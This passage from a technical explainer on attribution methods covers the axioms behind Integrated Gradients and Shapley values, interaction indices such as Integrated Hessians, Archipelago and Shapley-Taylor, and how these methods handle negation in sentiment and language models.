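The first claim would still be wrong if it included averages of paths. It relied on a 2004 theorem by Eric Friedman about cost functions that never decrease and cost shares that are never negative, but a model's output can decrease as an input increases, and attributions can be negative. Lundstrom and colleagues give a counterexample with the product x1 × x2, the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 0). Their path goes up to (0, 1), right to (1, 1) and down to (1, 0). It gives attributions of (1, −1), although x2 has the same value in the baseline and the input. The method satisfies the four axioms, but an average of monotone paths could never give a negative attribution here.

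To rule out such paths, they add an axiom called non-decreasing positivity. It requires that no attribution be negative when moving any feature towards its input value never lowers the output. They prove that a method for smooth models satisfies this axiom, completeness, linearity and dummy exactly when it is an average of monotone path methods. The proof adds a linear function steep enough to make the model non-decreasing, applies Friedman's theorem, and then subtracts the linear function's contribution. The result extends to networks with ReLU and max functions, provided the paths don't run along kinks. For min at (1, 3), the axiom excludes answers like (7, −6) but allows every split from (0, 1) to (1, 0).

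Sundararajan and Najmi's uniqueness results for baseline Shapley and IG needed the same repair. They had argued that any method satisfying linearity and affine scale invariance reduces to cost sharing. Lundstrom and colleagues give a counterexample, a one-feature method that always returns f(x') − f(x), the true change with its sign reversed. It satisfies both axioms but assigns negative shares of a rising cost, which cost sharing does not allow.

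After these corrections, the main results are:

| Source | Conditions | What they leave |
|---|---|---|
| Lundstrom and colleagues | Completeness, linearity, dummy, non-decreasing positivity | Averages of monotone paths |
| Sundararajan and Najmi, as corrected | The five shared axioms, demand monotonicity, non-decreasing positivity | Baseline Shapley |
| Lundstrom and Razaviyayn | A single monotone path, symmetry, affine scale invariance | IG |
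| Lundstrom and Razaviyayn | Completeness, linearity, affine scale invariance, non-decreasing positivity, proportionality | IG |
| Lundstrom and Razaviyayn | Completeness, linearity, dummy, symmetric monotonicity; also non-decreasing positivity for ReLU networks | IG |

Symmetric monotonicity requires that if the slope with respect to one feature never exceeds the slope with respect to another, anywhere between the baseline and the input, then the first feature gets no more credit per unit of change than the second. This applies even if the features belong to different models. For (x1 + x2)³, the two slopes are always equal, so the axiom requires equal credit per unit. At (5, 1), IG gives both features 36 per unit, but baseline Shapley gives 34 to x1 and 46 to x2.

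### Do the axioms decide the min case?

Demand monotonicity comes closest, because it needs only symmetry and completeness to exclude (1, 0). It has a clear purpose in economics, where a good sharing rule shouldn't reward people for withholding useful goods. If the workshop divided its output by IG, a partner with 4 frames would receive nothing, but could receive 2.9 bicycles by hiding 1.1 of the frames (treating frames as divisible). But features don't choose their values to earn attributions, so this argument doesn't carry over to explaining a model.

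The intuition behind demand monotonicity does carry over: a feature shouldn't lose credit by increasing if an increase never lowers the model's output. An applicant whose income rises might reasonably find it strange if income then got less credit for a higher score. But on IG's reading of min, frames get credit when they are scarce, and 4 frames with 3 pairs of wheels are not scarce. A seller's revenue can likewise fall to zero when there is a glut. Demand monotonicity therefore appeals mainly to people who already think that plentiful features deserve credit.

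Proportionality applies even less directly, because min isn't a function of x1 + x2. The axiom constrains min only when combined with linearity, rescaling and approximation by smooth functions. Its appeal also comes from cases where the units are interchangeable, like dollars in a fund. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn acknowledge that the principle doesn't always apply when investors make different kinds of contribution, and that it looks less natural for models than for cost sharing. Frames and wheels are different kinds of contribution, since no number of wheels can replace a frame. Symmetric monotonicity doesn't apply directly either, because the slope of min is greater for x1 in part of the region between baseline and input and greater for x2 in the rest.

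None of the axioms gives a reason to prefer one answer on min without a prior view of what credit should measure. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn think it unlikely that a single attribution method is best, and suggest using the axioms that single out IG to identify the contexts that suit it. The theorems are still useful because they show what a user must accept with each method. With IG, the credit for frames can drop from 2.9 to 0 when a few more arrive, and with baseline Shapley, five accounts of 1 can receive more credit than one account of 5.

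## What is lost when negation and intensification become one number per word?

A sentiment model scores how favourable a text is. Its features are words, which often change each other's effect. "Not" reverses the meaning of the word after it, and "so" strengthens it. Readers know what these words do, so they can easily see what an attribution leaves out.

### Two phrases with invented scores

The scores in this table are invented. Positive scores are favourable, and a blank stands for an absent word. Two blanks score 0.

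| | "not great" | "so nice" |
|---|---|---|
| First word alone | −0.4 | 0.1 |
| Second word alone | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Both words | −1.4 | 2.1 |
| Interaction | −3.0 | 0.8 |
| Baseline Shapley, first word | −1.9 | 0.5 |
| Baseline Shapley, second word | 0.5 | 1.6 |

For "not great", the interaction is −1.4 + 0.4 − 2.0 = −3.0, which is larger in magnitude than either main effect. The equal split adds −1.5 to each word's main effect, compared with 0.4 for each word in "so nice".

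The 0.5 for "great" is the average of two effects the word has in this model, and it matches neither. "Great" raises the score by 2.0 when it stands alone and lowers it by 1.0 when it follows "not". Deleting "great" would raise the score from −1.4 to −0.4, though a user who sees a positive attribution would expect it to fall.

One number per word misrepresents intensification less than negation, because both attributions at least have the right sign. But "so" is almost neutral alone, and its attribution of 0.5 makes it look mildly favourable. A user might expect it to improve "so dull" as well. "Great" in the first phrase also gets 0.5, so the scores don't distinguish a strong compliment that has been reversed from a word that only amplifies its neighbour.

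The same thing can happen on a larger scale outside text. *CO-GRAFT* (2026) measures how much a search agent improves when a model trained by reinforcement learning takes over some of its four roles. With one base model, using the trained model for the reasoning role alone raised accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, but that role's Shapley value was 10.3 points. The other 10.2 points were its shares of interactions with other roles, mainly decision-making.

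### A model with no negation and the same attributions

Suppose a second model adds up a fixed score for each word, with −1.9 for "not" and 0.5 for "great", so it also scores "not great" at −1.4. It has no interaction to divide, so baseline Shapley and IG both give −1.9 and 0.5. These match the first model's Shapley attributions, even though the first model reverses "great" after "not" and the second just treats "not" as a very unfavourable word. The attributions therefore cannot show which model has learned negation.

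Many other models fit the same attributions. For example, the interaction could be +3.0, with main effects of −3.4 for "not" and −1.0 for "great", which would make "great" an unfavourable word.

One extra query, on "great" alone, distinguishes the first two models, because the first returns 2.0 and the second returns 0.5. With only two words, this query also lets us calculate the interaction, since each word's Shapley attribution is its main effect plus half the interaction. In the first model, "great" has an attribution of 0.5 and a main effect of 2.0, so the interaction is 2 × (0.5 − 2.0) = −3.0. The main effect of "not" is then −1.9 + 1.5 = −0.4.

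As with XOR, the changes that Sampled Shapley records before averaging would distinguish the two models. For "great", the change is 2.0 or −1.0 in the first model, depending on the order, and always 0.5 in the second. With 25 orderings, about 5% of runs on the first model would give "great" a negative attribution.

In a longer sentence, "not" and "great" also interact with the other words, so one query isn't enough. Measuring how these two words interact in that sentence takes four runs, with the other words unchanged: one with both words, one without "not", one without "great" and one without either.

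Even an interaction of −3.0 doesn't prove that the model has learned negation in general, since it may only have learned that "not great" is an unfavourable phrase. A better test also negates an unfavourable word, such as "terrible". If both models score "terrible" at −2.0, the additive model must score "not terrible" at −3.9, while a model that has learned negation should score it above −2.0.

### How Integrated Gradients handles words

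IG needs a gradient, which can't be taken with respect to a word because a word is an entry in a vocabulary. Language models first split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replace each token with its embedding vector. *Integrated Directional Gradients* (Sikdar, Bhattacharya and Heese, 2021) gives the example of "Frenetic", which the language model XLNet splits into "Fre", "net" and "ic", each represented by a vector of 768 numbers.

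Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Choose a baseline vector to stand for an absent word, often the embedding of the padding token that fills up short texts.
2. Move the vectors of all the words together along straight lines from the baseline to their embeddings.
3. Compute an IG attribution for each dimension of each vector.
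4. Add up the attributions over the dimensions of each word.

If "not" and "great" are one token each, with 768 dimensions, the third step produces 1,536 attributions and the fourth reduces them to two.

Let z1 move the vector for "not" from its baseline to its embedding as z1 goes from 0 to 1, and let z2 do the same for "great". By the chain rule, the sum in the fourth step, which adds slope times distance over all the dimensions of a word, equals the slope of the output with respect to that word's variable, z1 or z2. IG therefore treats each word as a single feature that runs from 0 to 1, and it divides interactions between words by the rules in the earlier sections.

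The division then depends on what the network does while the sliders are between 0 and 1. Suppose the score is −0.4z1 + 2.0z2 plus one of these interaction terms:

| Interaction term | IG, "not" | IG, "great" |
|---|---|---|
| −3z1 × z2 | −1.9 | 0.5 |
| −3z1⁹ × z2 | −3.1 | 1.7 |
| −3z1 × z2⁹ | −0.7 | −0.7 |

All three models give "not", "great" and "not great" the same scores as in the first example, so their baseline Shapley attributions are identical. In the second model, "not" hardly affects "great" until the vector for "not" is close to its full embedding. Halfway there, z1⁹ is only 0.002. Because the effect rises so steeply near the end, Integrated Gradients assigns nine tenths of the interaction to "not". In the third model, the effect rises steeply with "great" instead, so "great" receives the larger share and its attribution becomes negative.

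Training uses the embeddings of real tokens, so it does little to directly constrain which of these models a network resembles. If IG assigns "great" 1.7 in one network and −0.7 in another, a user can't conclude that the networks treat any actual phrase differently.

Sanyal and Ren measured how far the points on IG's path are from the nearest word in the vocabulary, and proposed Discretized Integrated Gradients (DIG), which bends the path to pass closer to real words. For DistilBERT, a small language model, on film-review sentences, the average distance fell from 0.344 with IG to 0.227 with one version of DIG. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) addresses the same problem by searching for real words near evenly spaced points on IG's straight path.

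Sanyal and Ren compared explanations by replacing the 20% of words that had the highest attributions with padding and measuring how much the log-probability of the predicted class fell. On the same model and sentences, it fell by 0.95 with IG's ranking and 1.26 with DIG's. DIG did better on this measure in eight of nine combinations of three language models and three sentiment datasets.

It is less clear that the shorter distance caused the improvement. The correlation between distance and score averaged 0.32 over the nine combinations, but ranged from −0.68 to 1.00. The experiment shows that the choice of path can change which words rank first in an explanation of the same model, but it doesn't test whether either path divides a negation's effect correctly among the words.

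### Choosing a vector for a missing word

The baseline affects both methods because it determines the scores for absent words and the line that IG follows. Sundararajan and colleagues justify the all-zero vector by arguing that training tends to leave unimportant words with small embeddings, though they acknowledge that it isn't a valid input for a text network. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) instead fills the baseline with the embedding of a mask or padding token, or with the mean of all embeddings. It doesn't change the special tokens that mark the structure of the text, so they get no attribution.

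For example, a model trained to guess masked words may treat a mask before "great" as a likely word, such as "really". Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two masks score 0.3, "not" with a mask scores −0.9 and "great" with a mask scores 2.4. The phrase "not great" still scores −1.4. The main effects are −1.2 and 2.1, the interaction is −2.6, and baseline Shapley gives −2.5 to "not" and 0.8 to "great". "Great" gets 0.3 more than before, although the model and the phrase haven't changed.

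A user can also treat one feature as a background condition, as in the insurance example. If the baseline keeps "great" and the scores are the original ones, any complete method attributes −1.4 − 2.0 = −3.4 to "not".

*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) compares eight versions of IG for text, which combine two baselines, two numbers of steps and two kinds of output. The output is either a probability or a logit, the unbounded score that the model converts into a probability. This choice matters because the conversion can create interactions. Suppose "bad" and "terrible" each lower the logit of a positive review by 3, and the model adds the two effects. If the probability starts at 0.5, either word alone lowers it to 0.047, and both together lower it to 0.002. The interaction is 0 for the logit but about +0.41 for the probability.

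### Three early experiments on sentiment models

In 2020 and 2021, researchers developed several methods for explaining interactions and tried them on sentiment models. These were BERT and related models, which are small by current standards, so the results are mainly useful as evidence about the methods.

In *Explaining Explanations*, Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2021) introduced Integrated Hessians, which scores pairs of features by applying IG to IG's own attributions. They trained two models on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of film-review sentences. DistilBERT, which was pretrained on a large body of text, reached 91% validation accuracy, and a small convolutional network trained from scratch reached 82%.

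For "this movie was not bad", DistilBERT predicted a positive review with 98.2% confidence, and the convolutional network predicted a negative one with 97.6% confidence. Integrated Hessians gave "not" and "bad" a positive interaction in DistilBERT. In the convolutional network, the interactions were mostly negative, such as those between "movie" and "not" and between "movie" and "bad".

The two predictions don't depend on the explanation method. The positive interaction is consistent with DistilBERT having learned negation, but positive interactions can have other causes. Janizek and colleagues also found them between the adjectives in "a bad, terrible, awful, horrible movie", where nothing is negated. DistilBERT classified "a bad movie" as negative with 99.81% confidence, and the three extra adjectives raised this only to 99.84%. Each adjective adds less negativity when the others are present,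 which makes their interactions positive. This saturation can't explain "not bad", because it would leave the sentence negative.

The sizes of the interactions are harder to compare. The colour scale reaches 0.4 in the figure for DistilBERT but only 0.0015 in the one for the convolutional network. The convolutional network may combine the effects of its words almost additively, which would fit its mistake. Some of the gap may instead come from the method, because the network uses max pooling and Integrated Hessians relies on second derivatives, which are zero almost everywhere for a max.

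Single attributions hide interactions in two other reviews. In "a painfully funny ode to bad behavior", "painfully" has a negative attribution but interacts positively with "funny", which it intensifies. The second review praises a director for getting realistic performances from a "mainly nonprofessional cast". "Nonprofessional" has a negative main effect, but its interactions with the rest of the sentence make its attribution positive. The attribution of "great" in "not great" also differs in sign from one of the effects behind it. Janizek and colleagues also found word pairs whose interactions made little intuitive sense. They suggest that the training data may contain too few examples, or that the model has learned effects involving more than two words.

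Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu argued against reporting interactions as attributions in *How does this interaction affect me?* (2020). Responding to an earlier version of the Integrated Hessians paper, they pointed out that "bad" and "awful" can have a positive interaction even though both are unfavourable. Their method, Archipelago, finds groups of interacting words and scores each group with ArchAttribute, the change in output when the group is added to an otherwise blank input. For the invented phrases, ArchAttribute would give −1.4 to "not great" and 2.1 to "so nice", while their interactions are −3.0 and 0.8.

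They tested the scores on BERT, using the Stanford Sentiment Treebank and an underscore as the token for a missing word. For phrases, they measured the correlation with human sentiment ratings. For single words, they measured the correlation with the weights of a linear model trained on the same data. Both comparisons used only the highest and lowest 10% of each method's scores:

| Method | Words | Phrases |
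|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.568 | 0.737 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.168 | −0.018 |
| Shapley Taylor interaction index | 0.754 | 0.286 |
| Integrated Hessians | not available | 0.128 |
| ArchAttribute | 0.809 | 0.836 |

Janizek and colleagues call this a faulty comparison because ArchAttribute measures the total contribution of a group, while Integrated Hessians measures how far a pair departs from additivity. The objection is sound, because people who rated "bad, awful" were judging the whole phrase, so their ratings should correlate with its total score. A method that correctly assigns the pair a positive interaction would do badly on this test. The low correlations for the three interaction scores are therefore not evidence that those methods misdescribe BERT.

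The word test compares a method's attributions with the weights of a linear model, which gives "great" the same weight in every sentence and so can't represent negation. A method scores well if its attributions resemble those weights, even where BERT uses the context. Human ratings are also a weak test of faithfulness, because an accurate explanation of a model's mistake would differ from them. The results do support Tsang and colleagues' narrower claim that people find ArchAttribute's phrase scores sensible.

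Sikdar and colleagues studied negation directly. They trained three language models on film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank and IMDB and on business reviews from Yelp. One model, XLNet-base, reached accuracies of 91.5%, 96.7% and 97.9% on the three datasets. To find negations, they searched the grammatical structure of each review for a negating word followed by a phrase with positive or negative sentiment. For Yelp and IMDB, they picked 100 of these examples by hand.

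Integrated Directional Gradients (IDG) scores groups of words, such as phrases and clauses. In the review "Nice atmosphere. Cheeseburger was not all that.", it scores the first sentence as positive and the whole review as negative. The IDG paper concludes from selected examples like this one that the method effectively captures negation, but it reports no overall success rate.

The formula gives a stronger reason for doubt. To score a group, IDG integrates the slope in the group's direction along IG's straight line. Written out, this is

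IDG(S) = (sum of the IG attributions in S) / (length of the change in S),

where the length is the distance between the baseline and input vectors of the group. The later steps take absolute values, rescale them and add up the results for the groups inside each phrase. None of these steps uses any information about how the features interact beyond their IG attributions.

A linear model whose weights equal the average gradients along the line therefore has the same IDG scores as the original network. If each word in the invented phrase is a single number that moves from 0 to 1, and the interaction is the first term in the table above, IDG gives 0.56 to "not", 0.15 to "great" and 1 to the whole phrase. The linear model gets the same three scores. IDG's scores are also never negative, so the direction of each effect has to come from a separate sign. The classifiers recognised these reviews as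 negative, but IDG's scores don't show whether they used negation to do it.

Sikdar and colleagues warn that when an explanation looks wrong, we can't tell whether the data, the model or the method is at fault. The same uncertainty applies when an explanation looks right. Running the model on "great" alone avoids some of it, because this tests the model's output without dividing credit among words.

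### Negation inside newer language models

More recent work looks inside the model for the steps that produce a negation. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, tested six open-weight language models on 648 pairs of factual prompts. The prompts in each pair differ only in a negating word, as in "An animal that is an amphibian is a" and "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". For each prompt, they checked whether the model preferred the correct next word to the one that was correct for the other prompt.

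The models were right on 92% to 97% of the positive prompts but only 45% to 58% of the negated ones. Adding the negation still moved the model's preference towards the correct negated answer in 95% to 98% of pairs, though often not far enough to change its answer. Like the extra query for "not great", this comparison runs the model with and without a word and leaves the rest of the text unchanged.

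These prompts are also harder for an additive model. In sentiment analysis, a fixed score of −1.9 for "not" is enough to get "not great" right. But no fixed contribution from "not" can favour both "solid" after "not a gas" and "inland" after "not near the ocean". Zhou and colleagues use this to explain why negation doesn't fit accounts in which each word adds its own evidence for the answer.

They then studied Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B in more detail. In the early layers, information about "not" moves to the position of the word it negates. Middle layers then pass on a combined representation of the negated phrase. To interpret this representation, the researchers identified which words the output of those layers would make more or less likely. For more than 80% of the prompts, the promoted words included some related to the negated phrase, such as "solid" for "not gas". For more than 30%,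 the suppressed words included some related to the concept being negated. So the models seem mainly to build a meaning for the whole phrase, and to a lesser extent to suppress the original word.

Later layers often counteract this by promoting the answer to the positive prompt. When Zhou and colleagues prevented attention in the later layers from bringing in information from most other positions, Llama's accuracy on negated prompts rose from 50.5% to 67.8%, and Mistral's from 45.2% to 65.9%. This is stronger evidence about the models than an attribution, because they changed part of the computation and observed the effect on the answer. A single attribution to "not" would combine the effects of the layers that process the negation with those of the layers that override it.

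The study covers only explicit negating words such as "not", and doesn't cover sentiment or intensifiers. Words like "unhappy" and "seldom" may work differently. In "unhappy", the negation and what it negates can be a single feature, so word-level attributions have no interaction between them to divide.

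## Can interactions be reported instead of divided?

An explanation of "not great" could list its three dividends: −0.4 for "not", 2.0 for "great" and −3.0 for the pair. Together with the blank score of 0, these numbers reproduce the model's output at all four corners, and nobody has to divide the −3.0 between the words.

Reporting every dividend is difficult because a sentence of 20 words has over a million of them. Interaction methods therefore usually score only groups of up to k features, most often with k = 2. If the scores still have to add up to f(x) − f(x'), a method needs a rule for distributing the dividends of larger groups among the scored groups.

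### Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap

The Shapley-Taylor index of order k gives each group of fewer than k features its dividend. The score for a group of exactly k features is an average over all orderings of the features. For each ordering, the index switches on the features that come before every member of the group and calculates the group's interaction in that setting. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn express this as a rule that divides the dividend of each larger group equally among its subgroups of size k. When k = 1, the index is the Shapley value.

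In the study-room example, the dividend of 2 for book, desk and lamp becomes a score of 2/3 for each of the three pairs. The model has no pair interactions, but a user can't tell that from the scores.

Faith-Shap fits its scores to the model. For any set of switched features, the predicted model output is f(x') plus the scores of all the groups inside the set. *shapiq*, by Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues, defines the Faith-Shap scores as those that minimise a weighted sum of squared prediction errors over all corners, with no error allowed at the baseline or the input.

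The three-part workshop, min(1, 3, 8), shows how the two methods differ. Its only dividend is 1, for all three features together. With three features, all the corners between baseline and input have equal weight, so the errors are easy to compare:

| Method | Each feature | Each pair | All three | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 1/3 | – | – | 5/3 |
| Shapley-Taylor, k = 2 | 0 | 1/3 | – | 1/3 |
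| Faith-Shap, k = 2 | −1/6 | 1/2 | – | 1/6 |
| Dividends | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Faith-Shap has half the error of Shapley-Taylor, but it gives every part a negative individual score even though no part changes the output alone. Its single-feature scores are coefficients in a fit, so they don't measure main effects.

### Integrated Hessians

Integrated Hessians can apply IG a second time because IG's attribution to a feature is itself a function of the input. With the same baseline both times, the result for two different features i and j is

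Γᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − xᵢ')(xⱼ − xⱼ') × ∫₀¹∫₀¹ st × ∂²f(x' + st(x − x'))/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ ds dt.

Γᵢⱼ and Γⱼᵢ are equal, and their sum is the pair's interaction. The remaining term, Γᵢᵢ, also contains first derivatives, and Janizek and colleagues interpret it as the main effect of i. Summing Γᵢⱼ over every j, including j = i, gives IG's attribution to i.

These main effects differ from those defined in the first section. For the product at (1, 1), IG gives each feature half the output, and applying IG again divides each half in two. The main effects are therefore 1/4 each and the interaction is 1/2, although neither feature changes the output on its own. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show that for x1ᵃ × x2ᵇ the main effects are a²/(a + b)² and b²/(a + b)² of the output, which leaves 2ab/(a + b)² for the interaction.

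Integrated Hessians attributes part of an interaction to individual features, which Baniecki and colleagues call leakage. In their test case, x1 + x1 × x2², the dividends at (1, 3) are 1 for x1, 0 for x2 and 9 for the pair. Integrated Hessians gives 2 to x1, 4 to x2 and 4 to the pair. Interactions among three or more features also leak. For a product of three features, the method assigns 2/9 of the output to each pair and 1/9 to each feature.

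### Archipelago

Archipelago detects interacting features with ArchDetect, which calculates each pair's interaction twice, once with all other features at their baseline values and once with them at their input values. It divides each result by the distances the two features move from baseline to input, squares it, and averages the two squares. Archipelago then merges overlapping pairs until no feature belongs to more than one group, and scores each group with ArchAttribute, which the previous section described.

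Archipelago has no maximum group size, so it doesn't need to divide large interactions. For min(1, 3, 8), every pair of inputs interacts when the third input is present, so the pairs merge into one group with the correct score of 1.

But merging can remove the detail that a user wants. In x1x2 + x2x3 + x3x4 + … + x9x10, each interaction involves only two features, but the pairs overlap, so merging puts all ten features in one group. The group's score is f(x) − f(x'), which the user already knew.

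Testing each pair in only two settings saves computation but can miss interactions. In x1x2x3(1 − x4)(1 − x5), with every feature moving from 0 to 1, any two of the first three features interact only when the third is present and x4 and x5 are absent. ArchDetect never tests the pair in that setting. Tsang and colleagues assume that large interactions don't require a mixture of present and absent features, which is plausible when words are replaced with blanks but harder to justify for measurements.

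### Min at order 2

The function min(x1, x2) has only two features, so its Shapley-Taylor scores of order 2 are the dividends. At (1, 3) with a baseline of (0, 0), they are 0 for each feature and 1 for the pair. Faith-Shap gives the same scores, and Archipelago puts both features in one group with a score of 1.

For Integrated Hessians, start with IG's attributions at any input where x1 is positive and smaller than x2. They are x1 for the first feature and 0 for the second. Every point on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 3), apart from the baseline itself, is an input of this kind. The second application of IG therefore explains two simple functions:

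- The attribution to x1 equals x1 along the line. Its slope is 1 with respect to x1 and 0 with respect to x2, so IG gives 1 to x1 and 0 to x2.
- The attribution to x2 is 0 along the line, so IG gives 0 to both features.

Integrated Hessians thus gives x1 a main effect of 1, x2 a main effect of 0, and the pair no interaction.

Baseline Shapley and IG divide an interaction of 1 differently, and their extensions, Shapley-Taylor and Integrated Hessians, differ on whether there is an interaction. Their scores had to differ because each set adds back to the original method's attributions. Adding half the pair's score to each feature's own score gives (1/2, 1/2) for Shapley-Taylor and (1, 0) for Integrated Hessians. Baniecki and colleagues prove that the Shapley-Taylor index has this link to Shapley values at order 2, although Janizek and colleagues wrote that it does not.

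If "interaction" means a departure from adding up main effects, running the model at (1, 0) and (0, 3) is enough to show whether frames and wheels interact. Integrated Hessians measures how much IG's attribution to one feature depends on another along the line. At (1, 3), adding a few more wheels doesn't change the credit that IG gives to frames, so the Integrated Hessians value of 0 is correct for what it measures. A user who took that 0 to mean that frames and wheels don't interact in the workshop would be wrong.

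### Smoothing the kinks

The second derivatives of min(x1, x2) are zero wherever they exist, because the function equals x1 on one side of the line x1 = x2 and x2 on the other. The same is true of any ReLU network, which is made of linear pieces joined at kinks. All the interactions come from the kinks, where the second derivatives don't exist.

At (1, 3) this caused no trouble because the path from (0, 0) never crossed the kink. But when the workshop went from 2 frames and no wheels to 3 frames and 4 pairs of wheels, its path crossed the kink two thirds of the way along. If we set every second derivative to zero, the formulas give main effects of 0.06 and 3.75 and no interaction. These add up to 3.81, but the output rose by only 3.

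Janizek and colleagues solve this by replacing each ReLU with a softplus before calculating the scores, without retraining the network. In the workshop example, as the softplus gets sharper, the scores approach −0.03 for frames, 2.31 for wheels and 0.72 for the pair, which add up to 3. The corresponding dividends are 0, 2 and 1. Some networks don't need the replacement because their activation function is already smooth, such as GELU in DistilBERT.

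Smoothing also changes the scores at (1, 3), because the baseline (0, 0) lies on the kink. Replacing the ReLU in x1 − ReLU(x1 − x2) with a softplus of sharpness β gives:

| β | Main effect of x1 | Main effect of x2 | Interaction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1.57 |
| 10 | 0.84 | −0.02 | 0.24 | 1.07 |
| 100 | 0.97 | −0.01 | 0.05 | 1.01 |
| Exact min | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

An interaction of 0.24 would therefore come from the smoothing. Increasing β reduces it but takes more computation. For a one-layer network, Janizek and colleagues derive an upper bound on the number of integration points that grows with β².

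Ties are a more serious problem. At (2, 2), the whole path runs along the kink. The smoothed min's interaction is β/2 and each main effect is 1 − β/4. With β = 10, the interaction is 5 and each main effect is −1.5. With β = 100, they are 50 and −24, although the output still changes by 2. At (1, 1.01), the features are not quite tied, but the interaction is still about 12 with β = 100.

Janizek and colleagues cite a proof that replacing ReLU with softplus barely changes a network's outputs and first-order attributions. This example shows that the guarantee doesn't extend to interactions. As the softplus gets sharper, it approximates the ReLU better, but its second derivative at the kink grows without limit.

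### Keeping the dividends and the gradients

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn propose Sum of Powers, a gradient method without the leakage. Like Shapley-Taylor, it gives groups of up to k features their own dividends and distributes the dividends of larger groups among groups of size k. It divides each monomial among the groups of size k according to their members' exponents, so groups whose features have higher exponents get more credit.

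For min(x1, x2) with k = 2, Sum of Powers and Shapley-Taylor both give 1 to the pair and nothing to either feature alone. They disagree on the three-feature case min(1, 3, 8). Shapley-Taylor gives 1/3 to each pair, while Sum of Powers gives 1/2 to each of the two pairs that include x1 and nothing to the pair of x2 and x3, because IG gives all the credit to x1. So when a method reports dividends up to size k, the choice between equal and gradient-based division affects only interactions among more than k features.

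In a May 2026 paper, Baniecki and colleagues generalise this approach to other attribution methods. To explain the attribution of feature i, they treat it as the output of a new game whose players are the other features. They calculate i's attribution with different sets of the other features masked, then use the Shapley value to divide the change in i's attribution among those features. They call the results meta-attributions. The attribution i receives when all the others are masked counts as its individual effect.

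Meta-attributions have a direction. For min at (1, 3), IG's attribution to x1 is 0 when x2 is masked and 1 when x2 is present, so x2 contributes 1 to the attribution of x1. In the other direction, x1 contributes 0 because IG's attribution to x2 is 0 whether x1 is masked or present. Adding the two directions gives the pair's interaction of 1, as in Sum of Powers. With baseline Shapley as the underlying method, each direction gets 1/2. Meta-attributions therefore show both the interaction and how each method divides it.

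The strongest evidence for the method comes from experiments on vision-language models, which score how well a text matches an image. Baniecki and colleagues combined four pictures into a grid and measured how much of the interaction each explanation assigned between an object's name and its picture. For CLIP with four object names, an attention-based attribution method scored 0.25, the same as random scores would, and its meta-attribution version scored 0.90.

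Much of that gain comes from the test's design, because a single map for the whole text can't match each word to a different picture. Two existing interaction methods provide a more informative comparison. They scored 0.79 and 0.86 on the same task and took much longer to compute. On a larger model, MetaCLIP-2, the attention-based meta-attributions only tied with the better of the two, at 0.86.

They also explained an image generator, FLUX.1, by mapping which parts of a picture correspond to which concepts. With several concepts from the Pascal VOC dataset, the accuracy of the maps rose from 61% to 80%. This improvement came from averaging each concept's map over different sets of other concepts, so it doesn't show that the pair scores are accurate. They tested only a few prompts on the language model Gemma 3 and describe the results as qualitative.

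### Repeating IG more than twice

*Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (Butler, Feng and Djurić, 2025) extends Integrated Hessians to larger groups of features by applying IG repeatedly. Applying it three times produces a score for every ordered triple of features, and summing these scores over one position recovers the scores for pairs. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn had already described an extension to any order in 2023, but Butler and colleagues develop the theory in terms of operators and represent the scores as graphs.

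They tested it on 500 noisy samples from

3x1x2x3 + x4 + x5 + x5x6 + x6x7x8.

They fitted a Gaussian process, a flexible statistical model, and found that its second- and third-order scores showed the expected groups of features. They also explained the predicted prices of three houses in Taipei. In all three, distance to the metro, the number of nearby shops and latitude appeared to act together. Nobody knows the true interactions in the housing data, so this example illustrates the method but doesn't test it.

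Applying IG more times reduces leakage but doesn't remove it. For a product of two features with a zero baseline, the main effects receive half the output at order 2 and a quarter at order 3. For a product of three features, like the first term in the test function, only 2/9 of the output goes to the three-way interaction at order 3.

Applying IG more times doesn't recover the interaction in min at (1, 3). IG's attribution to x1 is x1 each time, so at every order IG assigns x1 a main effect of 1 and assigns nothing to the interaction. Shapley-Taylor and Sum of Powers, in contrast, recover every dividend once k equals the number of features.

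### Cost and software

With n features, the main methods compare as follows:

| Method | Interactions among more than k features | Cost of exact or standard computation |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Taylor | Divided equally among groups of size k | 2ⁿ evaluations |
| Faith-Shap | Spread over all reported groups to fit the outputs | 2ⁿ evaluations |
| Integrated Hessians (k = 2) | Spread over pairs and single features | About m × n² passes, for m integration points |
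| Archipelago | Kept whole in merged groups | About n² evaluations |

For 20 features, ArchDetect needs 422 evaluations, while an exact Shapley-Taylor index needs one for each of the 1,048,576 corners. Janizek and colleagues tried to use a sampled Shapley interaction index to explain 1,000 inputs with 500 features each, but estimated that it would take 1,000 hours. Integrated Hessians was practical at that size because graphics processors can calculate many second derivatives in parallel and fewer than 300 integration points were usually enough.

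A separate test used networks trained on labels made from 20 known pair interactions. Integrated Hessians found the largest interactions about as well as two Shapley-based indices and better than ArchDetect, even when the interactions were min functions. This doesn't conflict with its result of 0 at (1, 3), because the test used many inputs and only checked the ranking of the pairs. The networks also used ReLUs, which Integrated Hessians has to smooth.

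The open-source package shapiq makes the Shapley-based indices easier to use by providing seven algorithms that estimate interactions from a limited number of model evaluations, and a faster method for tree ensembles. Muschalik and colleagues also provide exact values for 2,042 benchmark games, so researchers can measure the error of new estimators. Their example code allows 1,024 evaluations, which would cover every subset of 10 features but less than 0.1% of the subsets of 20.

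For the much longer inputs of large language models, Baniecki and colleagues point to two methods from 2025, SPEX and ProxySPEX, that use Fourier expansions to find interactions among tokens. A Fourier expansion is a weighted sum of XOR-like functions that equals the model's output at every corner. If only a few weights are large, an algorithm can estimate them without evaluating every corner. How well this works depends on the model. An XOR of any number of features needs only one such function and a constant, while a min of n features needs all 2ⁿ functions, with weights of equal size.

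### How many scores can a reader use?

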